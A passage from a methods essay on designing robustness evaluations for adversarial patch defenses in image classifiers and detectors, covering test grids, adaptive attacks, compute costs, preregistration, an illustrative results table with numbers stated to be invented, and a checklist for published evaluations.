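Combining all the values gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 cells. Changing one factor at a time takes only 12, which are the trained condition and 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11 others. This shows which single changes cause a failure, but it can't reveal a failure that requires two changes at once. Zhang and colleagues found such a failure in the detector defense FNC, whose benefit disappeared only when the patch was both larger and adaptive.

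According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two parameters cause most software failures, and progressively fewer involve three or more. Software testers facing the same problem can therefore use a covering array, a set of tests that includes every pair of values at least once. Here that takes 20 cells, one for each combination of area and shape. But most of those cells change three or four factors, so a low score wouldn't show which change was responsible.

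NIST also warns that testing pairs of factors is not enough, and suggests covering all combinations of four to six factors for very strong assurance. With only four factors, that means testing the full grid. The rule comes from ordinary software, where nobody optimizes the input to cause a failure, so it may not hold for patch defenses.

In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tested models under one or two ordinary changes at a time, such as blur and brightness, then trained a second model to predict accuracy under three or four instead of running those combinations. This took 60% to 80% fewer runs of the tested model, and the overall error was below 7%. But the error reached 11 points when three changes were all strong, which is where a tester would look for failures. The changes were not adversarial, so the method could do worse on optimized patches.

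Their simplest check is still useful. If two changes act independently, a tester can predict their joint effect from the single-change cells:

predicted accuracy = accuracy with change A × accuracy with change B / accuracy in the trained condition

Arif and colleagues multiply accuracies without the division, but it is needed here because the errors the trained patch already causes would otherwise count twice. A measured score far below the prediction means the two changes together do more damage than their separate effects suggest.

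The proposed design adds six cells to the original 12, and each new cell combines two changes. Three use the 10% area, one with an upright strip, one with a searched position and one with four patches. Two use the upright strip, one with a searched position and one with four patches. The last combines the 1% area with a searched position, because Kimhi and colleagues found that even tiny patches can do great damage in the right place.

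Six more cells are drawn at random from the remaining 162 after the developer has finished the defense. If the defense fails in 30% of those 162 cells, the draw has an 88% chance of including at least one failure. If it fails in 10%, the chance is 47%.

| Design | Cells | Attack steps | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 12 | 6 million | Any failure that needs two changes |
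| Covering array for pairs | 20 | 10 million | Many failures that need three changes, and the cause of those it finds |
| Proposed design | 24 | 12 million | Pairs and larger combinations outside the 24 cells |
| All cells with up to two changes | 56 | 28 million | Failures that need three or four changes |
| Full grid | 180 | 90 million | Only conditions that are not in the grid |

The step counts assume 1,000 images per cell and one 500-step attack per image. Even the full grid omits some patches, such as a 7% patch or a star-shaped one.

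### Attacks, controls and the stopping rule

The main attack optimizes a new patch for every image, using gradients through the whole defended model. It uses 500 steps and ten random starts, and an image counts as wrong if any start succeeds. When the position is random, all ten starts share it so that the attack doesn't become a search over positions. When the position is searched, the attack first ranks the possible positions using a grey patch, and each start uses one of the ten worst for the model.

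Training also used gradient steps, so this attack alone wouldn't test the defense against a different attack method. The guide warns that testing only with the training attack is likely to overestimate robustness. A good second attack is the one in *Sparse-RS* (2020), which searches for both the content and the location of a patch without gradients. It takes up to 10,000 queries per image for an untargeted 20×20 patch. Running it on all 1,000 images would take up to 10 million forward passes per cell, so the proposal limits it to 200 images in each of three cells, or up to 6 million passes in total.

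Testing a second attack can matter more than testing another patch size. In one of Armory's detector tests, the Masked PGD attack produced the target object 99% of the time, while Robust DPatch did so 56% of the time. Changing the patch size changed either rate by no more than 10 percentage points.

The tester also attacks an undefended copy of the classifier in every cell and tries the resulting patches on the defended one. As controls, the tester applies grey and random-noise patches of the same size, shape and position to both models. In cells where the attack searches for a position, the tester runs a separate position search for each control patch.

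To check whether an attack has run long enough, the tester repeats it with twice as many steps on 200 images chosen in advance. If accuracy on those images drops by more than 2 points, the tester runs the longer attack on the whole cell and repeats the check, up to 4,000 steps. A score that is still falling at that point is only an upper limit on robustness. The tester excludes the 20% cells if a grey patch of that size, placed at random positions, halves the undefended model's clean accuracy.

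### What the evaluation costs

The full grid takes 180 × 1,000 × 500 = 90 million steps, while making one change at a time takes 12 × 1,000 × 500 = 6 million. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass. At an assumed 1,000 steps per second on one graphics card, the full grid would take 25 hours and making one change at a time would take less than two.

On these figures, anyone with a fast classifier could run the full grid, but the figures cover only one start on one model. The proposal needs ten starts on each of four models: the undefended classifier and three copies of the defense trained with different random seeds. The full grid then takes up to 3.6 billion steps, or about six weeks, and the 24-cell design takes up to 480 million, or less than six days. Stopping the attack on each image once it fools the model will shorten these times, while longer attacks, Sparse-RS and position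 searches will add to them.

The 24-cell design could take almost 14 months for a defense that runs its classifier 100 times per image. In that case, the tester could use fewer images and starts, but the intervals would be wider and the attacks weaker.

A weak attack can also be used to screen the 156 unused cells in the grid. Running 50 steps on 200 images in each cell adds only 1.56 million steps per model and shows which cells need a stronger attack.

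### What to freeze and what to hide

Preregistration prevents a developer from adjusting the test after seeing the results. As *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes it, researchers register their hypotheses, design and analysis on a public platform that records the time. They then follow the plan as closely as possible and report any departures. For a patch defense, the plan should contain:

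- the trained models and the attack code
- the cells, the images and all random seeds
- the stopping rule and the score that counts as a pass
- the main figure to report and the wording of the claim for each outcome

*Located but Not Releasable* (2026), a paper on a different topic, shows that a plan this strict can be followed in practice. Its authors fixed thresholds, test sets, seeds, statistics and the wording of their claims before measuring anything. They also stored a hash of the plan, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. All three criteria in the first stage failed, and the paper reports those failures as planned.

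A hash alone doesn't show when somebody wrote a plan. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives its plan's hash and the time the plan was frozen, but acknowledges that only a private repository records that time. A public registry would let readers check it.

In interviews for *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), practitioners liked that pre-registration discourages choosing metrics after seeing the results. Some complained about the time it takes, and one wanted to be able to update the plan later. Testers who use adaptive attacks need that option, because they may think of a better attack halfway through. The plan can allow extra attacks as long as the tester keeps all the original ones and uses the defense's lowest score as the result. The defense has to stay unchanged. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024)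 describes a contest on protecting secrets held by language models in which teams finished their defenses before the attack phase began. Attackers could then probe those defenses freely.

The random draw works best if the developer can't influence it. The plan could state, for example, that the next public lottery numbers will be the random seed. A colleague who didn't work on the defense could also hold the test images until the draw.

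Competitions have gone further and hidden the entire test. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 contest on faint noise added to whole images. Teams developed their programs on 1,000 public images, and the organisers ran them on 5,000 secret ones. The winning defense averaged 95.3% accuracy but scored only 11.8% against the most effective attack on it. The defense in 24th place had the best worst-case score, 53.6%. A developer who hasn't chosen average or worst-case accuracy as the main figure in advance can pick whichever looks better.

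The closest precedent for hiding the attacks is a face recognition contest. In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) gave teams examples of ten attacks and tested their submissions on four, without disclosing the settings. They describe the four as unseen, but one, PI-FGSM, was also among the ten. One team's attack detector had an AUC (the chance that it rates an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one) of 0.9888 overall, but only 0.7730 against an unseen attack that draws a grid of black lines over the face.

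Hidden conditions can also reorder a ranking. In *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) ranked attacks on driving models in two phases. The first phase used a known model, and the second added new scenes and a hidden model. The team that led the first phase finished fifth, and the team in 18th place finished second. The second-placed team had also changed its method between phases, so the hidden model may not fully explain the change in ranking.

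### Reading a set of results

All numbers in the next two tables are invented. Accuracies are in percent. On images without patches, the undefended classifier scores 76% and the defended one scores 74%. The recovered share, calculated from the other three columns, is the part of the avoidable damage that the defense undoes. Under the plan, a cell passes if this share is at least 50%.

| Cell | Defended, adversarial patch | Undefended, grey patch | Undefended, adversarial patch | Recovered share |
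|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained condition | 52 | 70 | 1 | 74% |
| Area 1% | 60 | 75 | 12 | 76% |
| Area 2.5% | 57 | 73 | 4 | 77% |
| Area 10% | 38 | 64 | 0 | 59% |
| Area 20% | 9 | 50 | 0 | 18% |
| Disc | 51 | 70 | 1 | 72% |
| Upright strip | 44 | 68 | 1 | 64% |
| Level strip | 43 | 68 | 1 | 63% |
| Corner | 58 | 75 | 3 | 76% |
| Searched position | 37 | 52 | 0 | 71% |
| Two patches | 46 | 69 | 1 | 66% |
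| Four patches | 26 | 68 | 0 | 38% |

The defense works about as well on smaller squares, discs and corner placements as on its training patches, and somewhat worse on strips. Placing the patch at a searched position lowers accuracy by 15 points, but the grey patch lowers it by 18 in the same test, so most of that drop probably comes from hiding the object. With four patches of the same total area, the defended accuracy falls by 26 points while the grey control falls by only 2, so the defense itself handles multiple patches poorly.

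It also fails at 20%, although half the images remain recognizable under a grey patch. Training another copy on 20% squares would help show whether a defense can do better at that size.

| Cell with two changes | Predicted | Measured | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and upright strip | 32 | 14 | 23% |
| 10% and searched position | 27 | 24 | 59% |
| 10% and four patches | 19 | 15 | 24% |
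| 1% and searched position | 43 | 47 | 69% |
| Upright strip and searched position | 31 | 30 | 60% |
| Upright strip and four patches | 22 | 20 | 30% |

In the first row, the 10% square and the 5% strip both pass, but a 10% strip brings accuracy down to 14%, 18 points below the prediction. With 1,000 images, that gap is far too large to be due to chance. Testing changes in pairs caught this failure, which the 12-cell design would have missed. The other scores are within 4 points of their predictions, so those changes seem to act nearly independently.

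The second row passes, but the classifier gets only 24% of the images right, which is too few for anyone who needs correct labels.

Suppose the defense also fails in five of the six randomly drawn cells. The 95% interval for the failure rate in the 162 cells runs from about 36% to nearly 100%, so the defense probably fails in at least a third of them.

These results would support this claim: "Under the attacks tested, the classifier labelled 51% to 60% of images correctly when a single square or disc covered 1% to 5% of the image at a random position, and 37% when the attacker searched for the position of a 5% square." They would not support a claim that the classifier "generalizes to unseen patches", even though it passed 9 of the 11 cells with a single change.

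### Changes for a detector

The same plan suits an object detector with these changes:

- Patch size should follow the object's bounding box. Armory's satellite-image test limits patches to less than 100×100 pixels on images of 300×300 to 500×500. A patch of 100×100 pixels would cover 11% of the smallest image but only 4% of the largest.
- Positions should also follow the object in a hiding attack, for example the chest, the lower body and the worst place on the person. In an appearing attack, the patch goes on the background.
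- The plan must state the number of patches per object and per image, along with the total area. A 2020 detector contest limited both: according to *Code for paper 'Fooling Object Detectors'*, attackers could change at most 2% of the pixels, in no more than ten connected regions.
- A patch meant for printing has to work on many images, so the attack optimizes a few universal patches per cell, each from its own random start, instead of one patch per image.
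- AP replaces accuracy, with missed objects and false boxes reported separately.

The last change matters because AP can drop for different reasons. In Armory's simulated driving scenes, small patches lowered an undefended detector's mean AP from 0.43 to 0.19. The share of objects it missed rose only from 37% to 40%, but false detections rose from 0.8 to 7.6 per image. A defense against hiding attacks would have done little for this detector. The test used only ten images per patch size, so the exact values are uncertain.

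Armory's DAPRICOT dataset shows that photographs of real scenes can cover nearly every combination of test conditions. It has more than 1,000 photographs of green boards in 15 places, with three board shapes, three distances, three heights and three camera angles. Covering every combination would take 1,215. Testers can draw a new patch onto the board in each photograph with matching lighting, so they can optimize patches against the defense without printing any.

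### A checklist for published evaluations

The 2019 guide warns readers not to follow its checklist blindly, and the same applies to this one. A "no" to any of these questions shows which claims the evaluation can't support, but it doesn't prove that the defense is weak.

1. Does the paper state every patch size, shape, position, count and attack method used in training and tuning?
2. Did the developers finish the defense before anyone ran the held-out patches?
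3. Do the test patches include sizes both below and above the trained range, as a share of the image or object?
4. Do the comparisons of shapes and counts keep the total area fixed?
5. Did the attacker optimize new patches against the complete defense in every cell that supports the main claim?
6. Does the paper state the number of steps, starts and positions tried, and show that more would not have changed the result?
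7. Do grey or noise patches show how much damage comes from hiding the object?
8. Did the testers try at least a few cells with two changes at once?
9. Can readers see the score for each cell, the clean score and the undefended score under the same attack?
10. Does the claim name the conditions that the defense passed, and does the paper report those it failed?
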